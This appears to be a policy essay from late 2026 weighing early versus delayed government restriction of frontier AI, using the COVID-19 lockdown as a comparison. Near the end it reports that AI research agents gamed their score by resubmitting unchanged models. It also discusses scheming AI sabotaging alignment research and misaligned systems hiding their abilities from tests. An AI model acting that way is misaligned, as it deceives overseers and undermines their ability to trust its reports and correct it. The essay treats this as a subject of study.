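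Each capability becomes harder to control as more actors get it, but the next, more dangerous one starts with few holders again. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, a law that takes a year to pass will come too late to control the capabilities that exist when drafting begins, but it could still be in time for later ones.

The rule would also have to cover the right models. The White House's voluntary framework for security reviews covers some closed frontier models but not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. Reviewing closed models earlier would not directly stop another developer from releasing an equally capable open-weight model six months later.

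### The frontier stays small

One reply is that the most dangerous models will remain in a few hands because they keep getting more expensive to build. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $300 million today, the largest run in two years would cost about $1.7 billion. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, matching today's model would by then cost about $20 million. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it would cost about $5 million. Many more organisations could then afford to build a model as capable as today's, but fewer could afford to build the newest one.

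Forecasts of the number of models near the frontier support this reply. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with almost no growth in that number through 2028. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 in 2030, although its other scenarios range from 3 to 56. If a law defined its threshold relative to the largest run, the number of models it covered would stay manageable. An agreement among the leading developers might be no harder to reach in 2028 than in 2025.

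But a moving threshold stops covering older levels of capability. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so today's largest model falls outside the factor of ten after about a year and a half. Anyone could then build a model of the same size without being covered by the rule. This is acceptable only if a capability becomes safe once the frontier has advanced.

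That is plausible to some extent for computer security, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI notes. But if last year's models could already help someone make a dangerous pathogen, their spread is still dangerous even when OpenAI has a better model, unless governments use the lag to improve screening or medical defences.

The supply of open-weight models is also more concentrated than their use. Most of the leading ones in 2026 have come from a few Chinese companies, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which pay for the training and give the models away. If rising costs or government pressure made them stop, the lag would widen. Western governments can't order them to stop, but reaching an agreement with Beijing about a handful of companies is a far smaller task than controlling millions of downloads.

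### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be the lag on specific dangerous tasks, measured with tests that developers haven't seen. If the lag of four to seven months also holds for the jump in April 2026, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack by about November. If matching it takes until late 2027, the largest advances spread much more slowly than average scores suggest, and defenders have longer to prepare.

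Better estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves would help as well. If it improves threefold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about four years to match today's best model. If it improves 60-fold, the developer needs a little over one. Researchers could narrow this range by training models to the same capability with each year's methods, at several scales, and recording the compute used and any help from stronger models. The published estimates mostly can't be used to separate the effect of a new algorithm from that of better data or distillation.

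Incident reports could show how much serious harm comes from released models that are a year behind the frontier, if investigators recorded which model an attacker used and when a closed model first had the same ability. If these models cause hardly any serious harm, control of the frontier matters most, and the number of developers there has so far stayed small. If they cause a lot, governments need to act before developers release the weights, even while very few developers have the capability.

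## Does acting later cost more once economies and politics depend on AI?

Even if a single company controlled a dangerous AI system, a government might find it hard to restrict that company once enough people relied on its products. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that people who cite this dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work, including his suggestions for easing it.

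The second half of the dilemma is entrenchment, in which a technology becomes harder to restrict as economies and politics come to depend on it. If AI is becoming entrenched, delay makes intervention harder, as the fifth premise of the COVID-19 argument requires, though for a different reason than in 2020.

### What a restriction costs

England's lockdown would have closed much the same schools, shops and offices each week whether it began on 16 March or 23 March, so its weekly cost hardly depended on the starting date. The late start made it more expensive because it had to last about a month longer. The weekly cost probably fell as people learned to work from home. In the epidemic people adapted to the restriction, whereas with AI they are adapting to the technology a government might want to restrict.

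As a rough formula,

monthly cost of a ban = V · (1 − a)

where V is the value of the work people do with AI in a month, and a is the share of that value they could replace by using another tool or doing the work by hand. Suppose V is $10 billion and a is 0.8, so a ban costs $2 billion a month. A year later, people do $30 billion of work a month with AI. Some firms have let go of the staff who used to do it, and a has fallen to 0.6. The same ban now costs $12 billion a month, or 6 times as much.

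The cost also depends on what the government restricts. A rule against releasing a stronger model doesn't take away anything that customers already use. Dependence on AI therefore raises the cost of withdrawing existing models much more than the cost of withholding new ones. Investors would still object to withholding new models, because many paid for data centres expecting better models.

### How fast dependence is growing

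Revenue is one imperfect measure of V, since customers presumably get more out of AI than they pay for it. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, citing one unnamed source. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the whole American AI market's 2025 revenue at about $41 billion.

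Investment is growing more slowly but is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware, though not all of it is for AI. The share of American firms using AI has risen more slowly still, from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

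Companies are also spending more on lobbying. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports. The companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method.

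| Measure of dependence | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | over $20 billion (2025) | near $70 billion (September 2026) | up to 3.5× |
| Capital spending by four firms | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (2026, planned) | 1.8× |
| Lobbying by three AI companies | $4.7 million (third quarter of 2025) | $7.5 million (third quarter of 2026) | 1.6× |
| Share of US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) | 1.2× |

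The cost of a restriction more than triples in a year if it follows AI revenue, but rises by about a third if it follows the number of firms that use AI. Much of the difference probably comes from existing customers spending more, which raises revenue but not the number of firms. Nearly four in five American firms weren't using AI by this measure, so most of the economy hasn't reached Collingridge's late stage.

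The investment creates a different kind of dependence, because an owner who borrowed to buy chips needs the income from them and will resist a rule that reduces it. In principle, the money already spent gives nobody a reason to keep training larger models, since it is gone either way, and the owners could use the same chips to serve customers. Collingridge thought that many small units leave a society more options than a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure, which is what the AI industry has built.

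Governments may also come to rely on income from AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is far too high, a finance ministry that had budgeted for such a sum would have a reason to oppose restrictions.

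### Rivalry can work against the industry

Competition with China gives the American government another reason to protect AI companies. A spokesman for Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors, argued for a single national rulebook while also citing the need to win the race against China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Some companies also sell directly to the military. Campaign Legal Center cites Palantir, which builds custom AI platforms for government agencies, including in defence.

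But rivalry can also be a reason to restrict a company. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A year later, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives wanted to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In between, Huang resigned over a scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. Trump's intervention is strong evidence of political entrenchment, but it also added momentum to the campaign in Congress for stricter controls.

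### What the political money bought

Lobbying budgets are still small for companies of this size. OpenAI spent more than $1 million in a quarter for the first time in 2026, while Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. Lobbying spending has also grown more slowly than revenue. The increase may partly be a response to the threat of regulation, which would suggest that restrictions had become more likely.

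Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. But the donors disagree about policy. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz support, wants one national set of rules. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stricter oversight. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

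Groups that want stronger AI safeguards spent slightly more on congressional races than Leading the Future did, about $39 million compared with about $34 million, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The two sides' most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written AI safety rules. One committee spent $8.3 million opposing him in a Democratic primary, and another, backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary by 39% to 35%.

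In the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of both networks' direct spending went to closely contested races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's riskier bets mostly failed. For example, it and another committee spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

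The money's main effect may be to deter legislators, which a count of wins and losses would miss. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and campaign finance records wouldn't show it because nobody would have needed to spend money against her.

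### Has resistance grown?

The clearest test of whether entrenchment has increased resistance would be to compare how the same people respond to the same rule at different times. A few cases from 2026 come close.

The European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July. Colorado's legislature replaced a 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the original. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

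In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

These cases have different causes. Colorado fits the entrenchment explanation fairly well, since a wealthy company and a sympathetic administration both attacked an existing law. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it said companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Anthropic's reason was competition. Trump had opposed most AI regulation well before September, and had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His vow is therefore evidence of strong resistance, but not evidence that resistance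 is growing.

Other evidence from 2026 points towards more regulation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. This was only partly a change of position, because OpenAI already wanted Washington alone to regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The same article notes that California and New York have passed more aggressive laws. A national law that replaced theirs could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations.

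In September, three days after Reuters' report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The essay is compatible with Anthropic's decision in February to give up its promise to stop alone, because a company that fears its rivals can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down together.

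On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. The agreement is weak evidence that the companies would accept restrictions, because they can abandon any part that proves expensive. It may even help them argue that Congress needn't pass a law.

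### The November elections

In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults already wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, as Hadas Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In 2026, a CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32% preferred that they continue.

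AI seems to have affected people's votes more in 2026 than before. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their choice for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. Democrats won both houses. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

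AI was only one factor in the election result. Voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about AI, as Nazzaro and Frazin note in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they mostly voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

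Texas shows how fast a politician's position can change. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still being issued, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building data centres. Here the industry's growth created opposition, because people could see the buildings and feared higher electricity bills.

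Stopping a data centre doesn't necessarily make AI models safer, however. Congress could satisfy many of these voters by making developers pay for their own electricity, and AI training could carry on as before. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the permitting process and protect other customers from the cost of data centres' electricity. That vote suggests that the two parties can agree on electricity prices, but not that they can agree to restrict what AI companies build.

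### Incidents against dependence

A government will presumably restrict AI when voters' concern about it outweighs the cost of the restriction. Suppose that cost triples every year, roughly in line with revenue, and a serious incident doubles voters' concern. The incident then offsets about 7.6 months of growing dependence (12 · ln(2)/ln(3)). If the cost rises by only a third a year, in line with the number of firms using AI, the same incident offsets more than two years.

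Concern about AI can rise within months. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, and by November members of Congress were proposing mandatory incident reports, shutdown mechanisms and a ban on superintelligence. But concern may also fade if a year passes without another incident, while a company that has reorganised around AI still depends on it. Waiting for an incident before acting therefore works only if the incident is alarming enough to change minds but not catastrophic, and if lawmakers act before concern fades.

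Because the AI industry is concentrated, the restriction itself is easier to enforce than a lockdown, which needed the cooperation of nearly everyone in England. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Few developers do so today, and inspectors could easily find them. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

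Concentration also helps the companies resist regulation, since a few firms with billions at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little to lose. But so far the companies haven't acted as a single lobby. Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's investors have spent much of their money fighting each other, and a government can use that division to find support for a law within the industry.

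The companies' influence over the FRONTIER Act seems to have weakened since July. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements for developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes.

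As of early December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. State legislators worry that a bad one could keep them from regulating AI for years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, objected to a proposal that would block state rules for three years. He called that "a lifetime in AI" at a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If the industry's revenue kept tripling each year, it would be 27 times as large by the time the states could act again.

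The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. This obstacle depends more on one president's views than on how many firms use AI, and it could disappear with the 2028 presidential election, although dependence on AI will probably have grown a lot by then.

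On balance, the events of 2026 support the claim that dependence on AI is growing, but they don't show that regulation has become politically harder overall. Companies and governments weakened several commitments early in the year, but public pressure for new ones had grown by the end of it. Much of this pressure concerned electricity and jobs, and little of it had yet led to binding limits on frontier models.

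No government has yet withdrawn an AI system that people had relied on for a long time. The closest case is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, but the model was three days old, and customers could return to the tools they had been using the week before. An order to switch off a model that thousands of firms had spent two years building into their work would show much more clearly how much harder withdrawal becomes once people depend on a system.

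## When is it better to wait than to act early?

Collingridge's dilemma also gives governments a reason to wait, because a government that acts early may restrict something harmless. This risk hardly mattered in mid-March 2020, because the British government would have learned almost nothing it needed to know by watching for another week. During the first wave of the pandemic, AI safety researchers were already arguing about whether the same was true of AI.

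### The exchange of 2020

Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, considered a gradual AI transition, defined as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. People often find a gradual transition reassuring because institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

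Governments failed to apply what they had learned from SARS to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were comparing COVID-19 to flu, and anyone who wanted to act early seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expected the same with AI, and doubted that a gradual transition would be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

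Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected institutions to have several years to respond to AI. He also thought researchers could find the causes of dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and fix them before anyone built powerful ones, whereas a government can't be sure of preventing a new virus and has to limit the damage.

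Shah had also argued that the pandemic posed many new problems, while the causes of misaligned behaviour would stay much the same as AI improved. Another reader objected that governments had failed at familiar problems, and that some countries had coped well with the same information. Shah accepted this but stood by his other two points. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics, for example by making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but said the fair comparison was then with pandemic prevention efforts before anyone had heard of COVID-19.

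Six years later, Shah's point about time holds up fairly well. At England's March rate, the epidemic would have doubled about 15 times in the two months in early 2020. AI capability, doubling every four months, would take five years to double that many times. Governments have no more doublings in which to act than they had with the virus, but legislatures work in calendar time, and five years is enough to pass a law and correct it. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, though.

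The evidence for his point about prevention is more mixed. OpenAI failed to contain its models in the Hugging Face attack and again in September 2026, which resembles the failure to learn from SARS, although OpenAI reacted faster the second time. In a later comment, Krakovna noted that governments had similarly improved during COVID-19, generally responding faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters would teach institutions to respond to warnings.

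Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI transition than a gradual one. The virus had no effect on daily life until it appeared, but in a gradual transition AI would already be doing much of the economy's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. One reader replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning. Krakovna partly agreed with Barnett. She thought the response in 2020 was most relevant to an AI transition lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 was most relevant to a gradual one.

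She doubted, though, that seeing AI's effects would make people worry about more powerful systems, because someone with a household robot might say that theirs wasn't trying to take over the world. The November 2026 elections support both views, since AI influenced many voters, but often because of electricity bills and jobs.

### A pause or a vaccine?

In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, Patel (2024) asked a conference audience what would make the whole world suddenly notice AI. Early in the discussion, someone objected that whether AI growth is exponential depends on what is measured, while for COVID-19 the number of infected people was an obvious choice. The difference between time horizons and the ECI shows that this objection was sound.

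Patel also described early actions that did harm. In the first weeks of 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made its own test and contaminated it, while the Food and Drug Administration kept private laboratories from making theirs. These decisions delayed testing until the virus was already spreading.

He compared a pause in AI development to China's zero-COVID policy, testing what he called an "edgy hypothesis". On this view, the policy only delayed the virus and caused China's people great hardship, and the real solution was the vaccine. The equivalent for AI would be a method for keeping superintelligent systems aligned, and a pause would distract from finding it.

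An audience member replied that containment has worked against Ebola, and that governments might all have supported it against COVID-19 if the virus had killed half the people it infected. Patel thought AI differed from Ebola because a country gains no economic advantage by letting Ebola spread, but might gain an enormous one by being first to AGI. He also noted that people can look up Ebola's fatality rate, but disagree widely about the risk from AI.

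The reply was that governments need the ability to contain a dangerous AI system even if they don't want a pause now. Before COVID-19, many people thought it was impossible to shut down airports, and then governments did it. Patel accepted this and agreed that early containment could buy some time, but said his main worry was that governments would impose the equivalent of lockdowns without working hard enough on the solution.

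Patel gave a pause less credit than the zero-COVID comparison warrants. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of death by 90%, and a country delays a million infections until everyone has had it. At a fatality rate of 1%, about 1,000 people die instead of 10,000. Saving those lives requires both developing a vaccine during the delay and preventing infections until people have received it. Similarly, a pause is much more useful if safety research progresses during it.

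### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a restriction costs K if the government imposes it now. If the government waits, it learns with probability p that it needs the restriction after all. It then pays m times as much, and the delay has also done damage d. Otherwise it pays nothing. On average, waiting is cheaper if

p · (m · K + d) < K

If K is 1, m is 3 and d is 1, the total loss from a late restriction is 4, so waiting is better when p is below 0.25.

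Now suppose that in 10% of the cases where the government needs the restriction, it finds out too late to act, for instance because somebody has published a model's weights. If the loss in those cases is 100, the average loss from waiting when the restriction is needed is 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 100, or 13.6, and waiting is better only when p is below about 0.07.

| Cost multiplier m | Damage d | Chance that action has become impossible | Waiting is better if p is below |
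|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.07 |

England's epidemic in March 2020 gives values for nearly all of these inputs. Infections were more than tripling each week, so p was close to 1. Arnold and colleagues estimated 69 days of lockdown instead of 35, which makes m about 2. Knock and colleagues' figures put d at very roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. A lockdown was still possible a week later, so the chance that action would become impossible was practically zero. With p near 1 and m about 2, waiting was worse than acting early even if one ignores the deaths.

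People disagree about every input for AI, most of all about p. The multiplier m could be large if dependence on AI keeps growing, but it could be below 1 if legislators learn from waiting how to write a narrower rule. If m is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the total burden of a late restriction is only 0.7, so waiting is better even for someone who is certain that the restriction will be necessary.

An early restriction may also fail, perhaps because it covers the wrong models. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing the problem, the limit on p doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, because the government may have to pay for late action as well.

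The size of the rare, enormous loss affects the limit on p more than anything else in the table. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the limit from 7% to about 1%. But the same reasoning can count against acting early if a restriction also carries a small chance of an enormous loss.

### Saving the pause for the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the risks of superintelligence, now emphasises the losses from not building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that an aligned superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400 by curing ageing.

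If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, people who wanted to maximise their expected years of life should accept a risk of up to 97% that it kills everyone. At that risk, a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without superintelligence.

Waiting can do better, because safety research reduces the risk. Let h₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, h₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching when the risk has fallen to

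(h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ + r)

If it is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, and if it improves very quickly, a short delay is enough.

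Bostrom then argues that a pause of a few months or years would improve safety more once AGI exists than it would earlier, and he summarizes his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the real one and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown. In some scenarios, it is even best to reach AGI sooner to get these gains.

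A week of restrictions was worth most at the start of the epidemic, whereas Bostrom argues that a pause in AI development would be most valuable near the end. He also lists ways an early pause could backfire. People might find it pointless and refuse a later one, the work might move to the military or to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, accepts that slowing down might make sense at the very end of the exponential but considers it risky. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

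Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He thinks most people would not accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

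In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it out to keep the text from growing even longer. Häggström sees such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might follow.

If safety research goes as planned, the basic formula gives a shorter delay each time somebody repeats the calculation. Three years into a wait of 9.4 years, for example, it gives another 6.4. This contradicts another critic's argument that the delay would be the same every time, so the launch would never come. But Bostrom concedes that people could keep postponing the launch for other reasons.

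Taking future generations into account greatly lowers the risk that people should accept when launching AI, and can justify waiting for decades. It doesn't change when a pause of a given length would improve safety the most. That timing depends on whether safety research speeds up once researchers have more capable AI, which Bostrom assumes but doesn't measure.

### Can AI do the safety research?

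*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some evidence for this assumption. The researchers gave AI agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open-weight model and checked the resulting score.

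The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, using the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 81% of the gap on one and 25% on the other would score 45%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

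The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports Shah's expectation that fixes developed on weaker systems can work on stronger ones, though that size difference is small compared with the difference between these models and the frontier.

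For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods, with each researcher given up to eight hours to work on one failure. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt and the researchers couldn't, and because Chen and colleagues picked the agents' best result from about 150 noisy scores. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. In an earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents also outperformed people at a harder research problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

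Chen and colleagues also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this same test, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model it trained would behave elsewhere.

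The original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the current one. The narrower title is better because an agent needs a benchmark to improve against, and some dangerous behaviour may be too new or rare to have one. Some may also appear only when a system works by itself for days, which makes every experiment slow. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

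The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. The monitor that caught them ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to hide. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats scheming as a separate obstacle. An AI system that deliberately conceals its aims could sabotage the research meant to reveal them.

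AI can already speed up safety research on failures that people know how to measure. That makes Bostrom's late burst of progress more plausible, but it's a weaker argument for waiting than it seems, because the agents ran on a model that customers could already use. A pause beginning in August 2026 could have run thousands of them. Waiting for better agents makes sense only if they will also find failures that nobody can measure yet and people can check their work.

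### Missing the moment

A plan to pause late works only if somebody notices when it is time to pause. An outbreak becomes obvious even without testing, because hospitals fill up a few weeks after infections rise. Patel pointed out that there might be no such sign with AI. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a developer might profit most by using its best model to build the next one and releasing neither. Outsiders might notice only that AI researchers were saying less in public and that electricity bills had risen.

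Dario Amodei has said that people in the industry and in Washington would know if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Häggström replies that a misaligned system might understand its situation well enough to hide its abilities. Tests can mislead even without deception. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe still passes each safety test 80% of the time. Some tests, like METR's tasks, have also become too easy for the best models.

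Noticing too late has the same effect on the waiting calculation as losing the ability to act. A 10% chance of noticing too late, at a loss of 100, also lowers the limit below which p favors waiting from 0.25 to 0.07. Someone who thinks p is 0.15 should therefore wait if they trust the warning signs and act now if they don't.

### Preparing without restricting

A government that decides to wait can still prepare by watching for danger, establishing the legal power to stop a project quickly, and securing model weights against theft and test environments against escape. These steps don't require developers to make their models weaker, and they are far less burdensome than a pause.

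Suppose preparation adds a loss of 0.05 and reduces the chance that action becomes impossible from 10% to 2%. For someone who puts p at 5%, the expected loss from waiting falls from 0.68 to 0.35, including the 0.05 for preparation. Waiting is now better than acting immediately whenever p is below 16%, up from 7% without preparation. Someone who puts p at 20% would still want to restrict AI now, but would need much the same monitoring to enforce the restriction.

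Inexpensive early preparation helped in the response to COVID-19. Patel traces Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, to work from 2004 by the economist Michael Kremer and a co-author. They worked out how governments could promise to buy a vaccine before it existed, so that companies would develop one without worrying that demand might disappear. One member of Patel's audience suggested that AI was at a similar stage in 2024. He thought it was time to write emergency plans and talk to other countries, but too early to ask anything of ordinary citizens.

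The US government lacked a suitable emergency power when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. It relied on export controls, which ended up cutting off every user. A law written in advance could have let the government order a fix for the specific weakness it was worried about.

Securing model weights is the most urgent preparation, since better security can't recover weights that somebody has stolen or published. Monitoring is nearly as urgent, because recognising an unusual change takes years of records. The permanent outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would help with monitoring, provided they can see unreleased models and tell a government what they find.

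Preparation has risks too. Officials could use emergency powers to favour a company or silence a critic, so these powers need time limits and court review. Bostrom also warns that badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork without addressing the real dangers.

Governments may not prepare even when preparing costs little. Krakovna pointed out that experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments hadn't stocked up on medical supplies. A government that plans to wait for evidence should decide beforehand which evidence would make it act, and put that into law. Companies may abandon voluntary promises under competition, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.
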